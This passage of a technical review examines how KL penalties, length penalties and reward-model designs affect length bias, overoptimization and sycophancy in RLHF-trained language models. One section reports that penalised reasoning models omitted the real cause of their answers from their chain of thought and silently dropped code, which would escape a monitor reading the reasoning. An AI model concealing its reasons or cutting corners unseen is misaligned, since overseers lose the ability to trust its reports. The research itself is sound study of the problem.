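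No single change worked on all three datasets. Augmentation did not reduce accuracy. On WebGPT, it removed 91 of the 130 added tokens and lowered preference by one point, while the higher KL coefficient removed 110 and lowered preference by five points. On RLCD, augmentation made responses longer and less preferred. Training only on pairs that the first reward model had scored with low confidence reduced accuracy on all three datasets and never beat standard PPO.

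The researchers also trained a reward model on harmlessness judgments, which often favour a short refusal. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen responses. The growth in length in the other runs therefore came from what their rewards favoured, not from PPO itself.

### What the KL penalty protects against

The strongest evidence for the KL penalty in these experiments comes from runs without a reward model. Singhal and colleagues rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length, then repeated the runs without the penalty (β = 0). The percentages here show how often each policy's outputs were preferred over those of the model before PPO.

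| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length reward with KL penalty | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length reward, β = 0 | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

A reward based only on length matched a learned reward model on all three datasets when the KL penalty was kept. Without the penalty, the policy produced longer responses on WebGPT and RLCD and lost much or nearly all of the gain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive filler is improbable under the reference policy and so greatly increases KL divergence. The policy would then incur the smallest penalty by reaching the target length with description that the reference policy might have written.

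These judges may favour longer responses, but that cannot explain the whole pattern, since the longer responses did worse. The KL penalty seems to improve the extra text, but it does not remove the incentive to write it.

*What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, makes a similar distinction. It recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.005 and a repetition penalty for policies that repeat themselves to collect reward. For correct answers that keep getting longer, it recommends changing how the training loss averages over tokens, so that extra tokens bring no advantage, and adding a hard limit on length.

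### The KL penalty as early stopping

A developer can also limit drift by ending training before quality starts to fall, which is called early stopping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) examined whether the KL penalty achieves anything more than early stopping in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Human judgments cost too much to collect at every stage of many runs, so they let a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy reward models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then trained GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

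$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where ln *d* = *a*/*b* − 1.

Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient and found that runs with and without a penalty had about the same gold score once the policy had moved the same KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would. The penalised runs also had a wider gap between proxy and gold scores, so the researchers left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

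In this setup, β sets the policy's position on a curve that the reward model determines. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *b* and nearly the same *a*, which made the peak higher and moved it further out, an effect that no value of β had.

Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be sensitive to training settings. Even at β = 0, PPO limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, which slows drift. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

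The experiment has a larger gap on length. The gold model was trained on human comparisons, so if the labelers liked long answers too much, that preference counts as true quality here. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out mismatches between labels and what people really want. They mention in a footnote that other InstructGPT experiments had produced very long answers where short ones would have been better, but the curves cannot show this kind of failure. The same problem affects early stopping in practice, because a developer has to decide when quality has peaked, and a judge who likes length will recommend stopping too late.

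### Varying β in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven values of β. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, and Gao's formula fitted them well. Runs with a small KL coefficient (β) often did best after a quarter of the data and got worse from there. With the same β, the smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones, so a coefficient that works for one model may give another a different KL budget.

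Rafailov and colleagues measured how much response length explained the variation in each trained policy's implied reward, the logarithm of π/π_ref. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and at smaller KL budgets. The researchers suggest that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget first learns the simplest features, such as length.

If so, a stronger KL penalty reduces the total change but leaves a larger share of it tied to length, which is worse than the proportional shrinkage that the theory predicts for weak optimization. The RLCD runs of Singhal and colleagues also suggest this, but their WebGPT runs suggest the opposite. Some of the link to length may also be arithmetic, because the implied reward is a sum over tokens. A small, even drift at every token produces a total that grows with length, even if the policy hasn't learned to favor longer responses.

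Correcting for length did not stop overoptimization either when Rafailov and colleagues added a length term to DPO's loss for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The model had higher win rates after adjustment for length, but it did worse than plain DPO at low KL divergence.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with a newer 3-billion-parameter Llama model. At β = 0.01, DPO with a length term peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. On Anthropic's dialogue data, at β = 0.05, GPT-4 preferred responses from DPO with the length term to the dataset's chosen ones 58.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO. A reward model ranked the two methods in the opposite order, with 83.9% for DPO with the length term and 81.8% for plain DPO. How much the length correction appears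 to hurt performance therefore depends heavily on the judge.

Raising β in DPO is also a weaker intervention than raising it in PPO. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons between them, with each response preferred once. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives the two equal probability. At any β, the loss would be the same whether they shared nearly all the probability or almost none of it, with the rest going to a third response that appears in no comparison. PPO samples from the current policy, so it would sample the third response as its probability grew, and the KL penalty would apply to it.

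Nguyen and colleagues show that DPO approximates the KL penalty well only near the reference policy. They corrected this by giving more weight to training pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. On the summarisation task, at a low β, the corrected version stopped drifting from the reference policy at about 30 nats and did not overoptimize. They compare this effect to early stopping. On the dialogue data, it won 74.0% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4. A better KL penalty helped here, but these results do not show whether it also reduced length.

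### A sweep beside a length penalty

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the closest recent comparison of the two approaches in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, while testing their own method, which penalises changes in the activity of the model's final layer. As baselines, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using PPO with five different KL coefficients, and using PPO with Singhal's length penalty. GPT-4 compared each baseline with the new method. The table shows each baseline's wins plus half its ties, so higher is better.

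| | General dialogue (AlpacaFarm) | Summarisation (TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 26% | 14% |
| PPO, no penalty | 22% | 23.5% |
| β = 0.0001 | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| β = 0.001 | 30.5% | 26% |
| β = 0.01 | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| β = 0.1 | 30% | 30.5% |
| β = 0.5 | 28.5% | 25.5% |
| Length penalty | 29% | 38% |

Both columns rise and then fall as β grows, as expected if a weak penalty permits overoptimization and a strong one prevents learning. The best β is ten times larger for summarisation than for dialogue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier findings and also concludes that the best β depends strongly on how reliable the feedback is, so no single value suits every dataset.

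When β was well chosen, the KL penalty beat the length penalty on dialogue. The length penalty won clearly on summarisation, where being concise is part of the task. Miao and colleagues repeated both tests with three other models of about the same size and found the same pattern in all three. Two human experts who judged the Llama 3 responses also ranked the baselines in the same order.

The best evidence that correcting the reward for length doesn't always beat a stronger KL penalty comes from dialogue training. The length-penalised policy improved more steadily than plain PPO but still declined late in the run. Miao and colleagues attribute the decline to flaws other than length, such as excessive caution, that the reward model also scored highly. The KL penalty limits every kind of drift, including kinds that nobody has identified. It held off the decline, but the gains were smaller.

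The comparison is indirect because the experimenters never tested the two baselines against each other. The scores also measure overall quality, not how much length each method removed. They show which penalty produced the better model on a given task, but not which one removes length bias with less loss of quality.

### Training without a KL penalty

Many recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL penalty because a program can check the answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes this argument, and *DAPO* (2025) adds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

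The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001 and without a KL penalty. In the second stage of training, even this small coefficient pulled the policy almost all the way back to the reference policy, and scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The developers used β = 0 for every model they released.

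The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the KL penalty significantly restricted the growth of responses in one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero. In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), which trained models to reason before translating, responses grew longer over time without the penalty (β = 0), though most of the gain in translation quality came before that growth. Developers of reasoning models often want longer reasoning, and the penalty cannot distinguish it from padding.

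*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) allows a comparison between removing the KL penalty and changing the reward. All the runs started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and were scored on mathematics problems, where a judge's preference for length can't affect the score.

| | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5% | 825 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 53.4% | 763 |
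| GRPO, β = 0 | 54.0% | 779 |
| GRPO with a reward designed for efficiency, β = 0 | 53.3% | 560 |

The KL penalty shortened responses by 16 tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while changing the reward shortened them by 219 tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. A larger β would presumably have had a larger effect, so this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the KL penalty would lose if it shortened responses by the same amount. It does show that changing the reward can make responses much shorter with little loss of accuracy when correctness is easy to check. These results are weak evidence about chat training, where the reward itself may favour long or agreeable answers.

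### Sycophancy

Singhal and colleagues measured length and preference, Gao and colleagues measured a gold score, and Miao and colleagues measured overall quality. Shapira and colleagues predicted mathematically how optimization pressure changes agreement with false beliefs, but there is no comparable set of runs measuring sycophancy at different values of β.

A stronger KL penalty brings the trained policy's level of sycophancy closer to the reference policy's, so it can reduce sycophancy only if the reference policy is less sycophantic. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether this was the case in three open model families whose developers had released the model after each stage of training. The table gives the rate of each behaviour after supervised fine-tuning, then after preference training with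 DPO or a variant.

| | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the rate in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The rate at which Tülu 3 sided with the user's opinion rose the most. A KL penalty strong enough to undo preference training entirely would lower that rate from 92% to 85%, but it would also raise the rate at which the model drops correct answers from 45% to 51%.

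These results cast some doubt on the common view that sycophancy comes mainly from human preferences. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and included no PPO runs, so a different reward model could still add much more sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also count agreement on matters of opinion as sycophancy, although the user may not be wrong in those cases.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions and found that two sycophantic behaviours appear at different stages of training. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every model shifted toward that answer, including base models, which are trained only to predict text. The base models largely did not give up an answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't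 think that's right", but every model with further training did, including those that had only had supervised fine-tuning. A reference policy taken after supervised fine-tuning would therefore already show both behaviours.

Yao and colleagues also distinguish how strongly a user's claim influences a model from how confident the model already was in its answer. Later training tends to make models more confident. A KL penalty that pulled a model back toward a less confident reference policy could therefore make it change more answers, even if users' claims influenced it no more than before.

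There is another reason to expect the penalty to work less well on agreement than on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that longer responses accumulate disproportionately more KL divergence, so the penalty discourages length directly to some extent. Agreement can depend on a single early choice between "yes" and "no", after which the text may continue as it would have under the reference policy. Moving that choice from 20% "yes" to 80%, as in the earlier two-response example, then adds 0.83 nats of KL divergence, however long the answer is. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

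*Reward Bias Substitution* explains that, in DPO with unreliable feedback, regularization strong enough to prevent overoptimization also blocks the large updates needed to correct errors left over from supervised fine-tuning. If the reference policy is already sycophantic, a larger β makes it harder for a reward that penalises agreement with false claims to move the trained policy away from that reference.

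## Subtracting a penalty for length

The simplest way to correct a reward for length leaves the reward model alone. The policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. The training code then counts the response's tokens, |*y*|, subtracts a multiple of that count from the score, and updates the policy on the difference:

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

The table shows the calculation for four responses to one prompt, with a correction weight λ of 0.01 per token.

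| Length in tokens | Reward | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 1.3 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| 300 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 3.9 | 4.0 | −0.1 |

GRPO compares each response with the average for its group. It would make the two longer responses more likely if it used the original rewards, which average 2.5. With the differences, which average zero, it would favour the 300-token and 100-token responses. The 400-token response would no longer be favoured because its original reward, although the highest, is not high enough for its length.

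### Choosing the weight

The weight in this example makes the penalised reward uncorrelated with length. Subtracting λ|*y*| lowers the reward's covariance with length by λ times the variance of length, so the covariance reaches zero at

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, |y|)}{\mathrm{Var}(|y|)} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_{|y|}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between reward and length and the two σs are their standard deviations. In the table the covariance is 125 and the variance 12,500, which gives 0.01. This is also the slope of the straight line that best fits reward against length. Doubling the weight would produce an equally strong preference for short responses.

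As the earlier worked example showed, the weight should be smaller if longer responses deserve part of their bonus.

A weight that suits one reward model may not suit another, because reward models score on different scales. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracted 0.001 per character from the scores of 33 open reward models. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. They then estimated the bias from the scores themselves, by predicting each response's reward from the scores of responses of similar length. Subtracting that prediction reduced the correlation to 0.02.

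In one experiment, the fixed penalty, though cruder, still produced about three quarters of the local estimate's improvement in win rate. They used each version of the reward to choose the best and worst of five responses per prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on those pairs with DPO. The model's win rate, as scored by a judge and adjusted for differences in length, was 41.0% with the original reward, 48.4% with the fixed penalty and 50.5% with the local estimate.

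The penalty that Singhal and colleagues used has a weight per token of σ/*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of recent rewards and *N* is a maximum response length. It therefore adapts to the scale of the reward, but not to how strongly the reward depends on length. When the correlation between reward and length is 0.72, as on WebGPT, and *N* = 100, the weight matches the formula above only if response lengths have a standard deviation of 72 tokens. If lengths vary less, the penalty is too weak.

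### Why the weight goes stale

The covariance and variance in the formula are calculated from the policy's current responses, which change during training. Suppose the policy in the example starts writing responses of 400 to 700 tokens, and in that range the reward rises by only 0.002 per token. An extra 100 tokens then adds 0.2 to the reward but increases the penalty by 1.0. The old weight is five times too large, so the policy gets a higher score by leaving out useful detail. A developer could recalculate the slope on each batch, but the estimate becomes noisy if most responses have similar lengths.

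Real reward models show this kind of bend. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. Up to about 100 tokens, the predicted score rose almost in proportion to length. Beyond that it flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A single penalty rate per token is therefore too low for short responses and too high for long ones.

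Zhao and colleagues then trained the reward model to keep its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve, updating the curve during training. The table compares this method with a linear penalty. It gives average lengths in tokens and length-adjusted win rates against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4.

| | Qwen2.5 7B, best-of-8 | Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | Gemma 2 9B, best-of-8 | Gemma 2 9B, DPO |
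|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 68.3%, 148 | 58.6%, 254 | 62.9%, 179 | 57.4%, 267 |
| Linear penalty | 69.2%, 144 | 57.7%, 227 | 62.7%, 158 | 57.8%, 250 |
| Fitted curve | 72.6%, 125 | 62.2%, 174 | 66.7%, 123 | 59.5%, 189 |

The linear penalty changed little in either direction. It shortened responses by only 3–12%, so a heavier penalty might have come closer to the fitted curve. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that the ideal correlation is exactly zero, because people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

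### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty into the loss. They wrote down the optimal policy for the penalised reward *r* − λ|*y*| and solved for *r*, which gives DPO's usual expression plus λ|*y*|. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model produces

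$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \lambda\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

When the preferred response is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the choice, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the two responses differ by 100 tokens. At the first training step, the pair has a weight of 0.27 if the longer response was preferred and 0.73 if the shorter one was. In plain DPO, the weight would be 0.5 in both cases.

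Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses in the data are only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens versus 76 for dialogue. Plain DPO nevertheless produced responses about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller KL coefficient β made them even longer.

The experimenters varied both β and λ, which allows a comparison at equal length. Some runs with a low β and a length term produced responses as short as those from plain DPO at β = 0.5. The length-penalised runs had GPT-4 win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries, and they had moved further from the reference policy. Since the lengths matched, GPT-4's bias toward long answers cannot explain the difference. This is the most direct evidence that a length penalty reduces helpfulness less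 than a stronger KL penalty does, although it comes from one small model and 256 responses per setting.

In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, DPO with a length term sometimes did worse than plain DPO. They compared the two at the same KL divergence or the same β, not at the same length, so longer responses may have led the judge to favor plain DPO.

The length term also changed the course of training. On dialogue at β = 0.1, plain DPO nearly doubled response length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked then, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With the length term, the win rate improved steadily over two epochs and finished higher, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and about half the length. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO learns length first and then fails to learn subtler features.

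Their analysis also shows why the training data are a poor guide to λ. DPO's implied reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the trained policy's own responses. A developer who calculated λ from the dataset would set it close to zero, which would be far too small once the policy began to write longer responses.

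### When brevity becomes the goal

Singhal and colleagues found that a length penalty kept the reward from rising at all on two of their three datasets. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trace such failures to the subtraction itself, because a policy can then raise its total reward by writing less, even if the answer gets no better.

GRPO can magnify this effect, because it usually divides the differences within a group by their standard deviation. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers, each with a reward of zero, at lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. After a length penalty and the division, their values are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The division cancels λ, so these values are the same however small λ is. When the model cannot solve a problem, it learns only to give shorter wrong answers.

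Li and colleagues tried several weights, and in every case length fell quickly and the task reward declined. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes an attempt to prevent this by centring the penalty on zero within each group, so that shortening every response earns nothing. The model still shortened its reasoning, and its accuracy fell as a result.

Li and colleagues multiply instead of subtracting. With *c* for the strength of the penalty, the new reward is

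$$r(x,y)\cdot\frac{1}{1 + c\,|y| / \overline{|y|}}$$

where the bar marks the average length for that prompt's group. A response with a reward of zero stays at zero whatever its length, and brevity matters more as the reward rises. The method needs rewards that are never negative. For chat, the researchers therefore compared each score with that of a reference response and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

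They trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from Chatbot Arena, using a learned reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The table gives scores and average response lengths in tokens on two chat benchmarks, of which only AlpacaEval adjusts for length.

| | Qwen3 4B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3 4B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3 8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.6, 1,139 | 40.1, 737 | 77.2, 1,171 | 50.2, 778 |
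| GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 | 33.9, 1,993 | 90.6, 2,343 | 53.5, 1,670 |
| GRPO with multiplicative penalty | 85.9, 1,377 | 44.1, 859 | 92.8, 1,178 | 55.8, 765 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's responses stayed at their original length, and it gained more than it did under plain GRPO. Plain GRPO made the smaller model's AlpacaEval responses nearly three times as long and lowered its length-adjusted score, while training with the length penalty raised the score. Li and colleagues did not test a higher KL coefficient, so these runs can't establish which approach works better. But they show that a current chat model can become more helpful without writing longer responses, even with a very weak KL penalty.

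If the strength *c* is too large, the penalty can discourage the model's best responses. Li and colleagues chose the largest *c* at which a response with the group's top reward and average length would still score at least the group's average after the penalty in at least 99.9% of groups. This gave 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat, so a value that works for one kind of reward can be hundreds of times too large for another.

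### Hard prompts and easy prompts

A fixed limit on length is the same for a difficult proof as for a simple sum. Li and colleagues measured the consequences with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on two sets of mathematics problems. One of them, AIME, is much harder than the other. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
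| Limit of about 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
| Penalty scaled by spread of lengths, weak | 41.4%, 9,544 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
| Penalty scaled by spread of lengths, stronger | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 44.0%, 8,760 | 88.7%, 2,405 |

The fixed limit lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on the hard problems and by less than one point on the easier ones. A gentler threshold penalty starts shortly before the maximum length and grows linearly up to it. This mainly discourages responses that would exceed the maximum, so it doesn't reduce padding in chat answers of ordinary length.

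The usual remedy is to set the penalty separately for each prompt. Arora and Zanette proposed a widely used version in 2025, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives as

$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\cdot\left(1 - \lambda\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y| - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and the mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of correct answers to the same prompt. Wrong answers receive zero at any length, so a model gains nothing by making them short. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) points out that too large a coefficient in such a penalty can push the reward for a long correct answer toward zero, hardly above the reward for a wrong one.

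The two rows with poor MATH500 scores come from models trained with this formula. On easy problems a model's correct answers have similar lengths, so the standard deviation is small and a few extra tokens incur a large penalty. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2*i* by 90 degrees, one of these models wrote a single line of garbled trigonometry and answered −2*i* instead of −2 + 7*i*. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by the average length, which does not shrink toward zero as the answers become more similar in length.

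Other methods estimate difficulty directly. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) tracks how often the model solves each problem and penalises each token more on those it usually gets right. This gave higher accuracy on the hardest problems than a uniform penalty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by a power of the success rate. With a power of one, correct answers to a problem that the model solves one time in eight receive an eighth of the full penalty. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalises only responses longer than the median correct answer, and places most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least.

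Open-ended chat has no success rate to measure. One alternative is Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, which *CoLD* (2025) describes as splitting the reward into length and quality components and recombining them according to the prompt. A long response could then keep some of its length bonus if the prompt asked for a detailed explanation, but lose it if the prompt was a yes/no question.

### Penalties that save cost

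Most recent work on length penalties concerns reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Generating this text takes a lot of compute. The formulas resemble those for chat, but they solve a different problem. In chat, the penalty can cancel a length bias that the learned reward model may have. A program that checks mathematical answers has no such bias, and reasoning grows because extra steps sometimes raise the chance of a correct answer.

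If the reward is biased toward length, the correct penalty weight in principle equals the undeserved part of the length bonus. For a reward based on correctness, the right weight depends on how much accuracy a developer would give up to save tokens. A reasoning model that loses half a point of accuracy and half its length may be a success. But if a chat model loses useful detail because the penalty was too large, the correction has replaced a bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones.

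A length penalty sometimes leaves accuracy unchanged or even improves it. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that began at 52.4% on AIME 2024 with 13,213 tokens per answer. Plain GRPO brought it to 57.1% with 11,079 tokens, and the multiplicative penalty brought it to 60.1% with 7,923. They argue that shorter reasoning concentrates the learning signal on the steps that matter. A model from another project, trained for maximum brevity, used 3,272 tokens but scored 49.5%, below the starting point.

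### Side effects on reasoning

People who oversee reasoning models often read the chain of thought to learn why a model gave an answer. A length penalty could make this harder if it leads the model to omit the real reason. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things.

In early 2026 two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics, penalising length only in correct answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought gave the hint as a reason. The rate at which it did so rose as training made the reasoning shorter. For the most heavily penalised Qwen model, response length accounted for less than half of the increase, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for the rest.

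Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, but they counted any mention of the hint as a pass. If the model mentions the professor in its chain of thought and then insists that it reasoned independently, it passes their test but fails the stricter one.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, applied three kinds of length pressure to three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They tested whether a model's chain of thought helps a second model predict the first one's answers to similar questions. It helped less after training in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models became less consistent. Before training, for example, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After training, it predicted diabetes for 91% of those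 patients, about half of the prediabetic ones and a quarter of those with normal glucose, though its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk factor.

They also ran a test more like the one with hints, in which a monitor read the chain of thought and judged whether an added cue had influenced the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model's score fell by more than 0.08 when the cue was the user's own views, and the trained models were no more sycophantic than before. When the cue was a misleading suggestion in a medical question, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models lost more than 0.2 under the tightest length target. Some stopped mentioning the suggestion, while others presented it as agreeing with a conclusion they had reached on medical grounds.

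Qwen3-4B also took shortcuts in the study that found the improvement on hints. The task was to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained exactly one. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalised model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. When asked to work step by step, it checked word by word again.

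In another task, the model had to move one function out of a piece of code and return the complete result. After training with the penalty, it often made the change correctly but left out the unchanged code that followed. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part also needed editing, performance recovered fully. The chain of thought did not mention the decision to leave code out, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed it.

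## Reward models that score length and quality separately

Researchers have also tried to remove the length bias from the reward model's own scores, instead of subtracting a length penalty during reinforcement learning. The best-known attempt is *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else. It discards the length output before training the policy.

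### How ODIN splits the reward

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer at the end. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, or features, *h*(*x*, *y*). The extra layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the reward. ODIN has two such layers, called heads, which share the same features:

$$r_Q(x,y) = W_Q\,h(x,y), \qquad r_L(x,y) = W_L\,h(x,y)$$

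Here *Q* stands for quality and *L* for length. Three losses train the model. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to the sum of the heads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w) + r_L(x,y_w) - r_Q(x,y_l) - r_L(x,y_l)\big)$$

The two heads together therefore have to explain the labelers' choices, including any that they made because of length. This loss has the same value however the heads divide the reward between them, so a correlation loss decides the division:

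$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r_L, |y|)$$

The training code calculates each correlation ρ across a batch of responses. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's score increases linearly with length and the quality head's score is uncorrelated with length.

The orthogonality loss, $|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, is zero when the two lists of weights are at right angles, so minimising it pushes the heads to use different directions in the feature space. Setting all of the quality head's weights to zero would also make the loss zero, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. They add the losses with equal weight, counting the correlation loss once for the preferred responses and once for the rejected ones. After training, they discard the length head and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

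The four responses in the length-penalty example had rewards of 1.3, 1.3, 3.5 and 3.9, at lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. If the two heads' scores had to add up to these rewards, a perfect split would give length scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and quality scores of 0.3, −0.7, 0.5 and −0.1. A length penalty with the right weight produces the same quality scores.

ODIN makes the correction earlier, while the reward model is still in training, so the model can learn to rely on other features. The developer also has no penalty weight to tune during reinforcement learning. The correction can still become less effective over time, because Chen and colleagues remove the correlation with length on responses from the preference data, and the policy may later write quite different responses.

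### How much length bias remains

Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and two versions of ODIN on comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. An earlier version of *ODIN* reports 22,065 training comparisons. The preferred response was the longer one in 66% of test pairs.

| | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred |
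|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.45 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The score's correlation with length disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than one point. The rank correlation between score and length also fell to about zero, although the loss targets only linear correlation.

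The last two columns are less encouraging. They imply that ODIN's quality head still chose the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. The labelers chose the longer response in 66%.

A score can be uncorrelated with length and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 20 and 40 tokens, another has answers of 400 and 420 tokens, and a reward model gives the shorter answer in each pair 1 point and the longer one 2. The longer answer always wins, yet the correlation between score and length across the four answers is only 0.05, because most of the variation in length is between prompts. Reinforcement learning depends on how the reward ranks different answers to the same prompt. ODIN could therefore reduce its correlation loss by giving lower scores to all answers to prompts that tend to get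 long ones, without changing those rankings.

Chen and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Some of the remaining preference for longer answers is probably justified, since they are sometimes better, but a correlation near zero is weaker evidence of an unbiased reward model than it seems.

### The KL penalty, clipping and a length penalty in one setting

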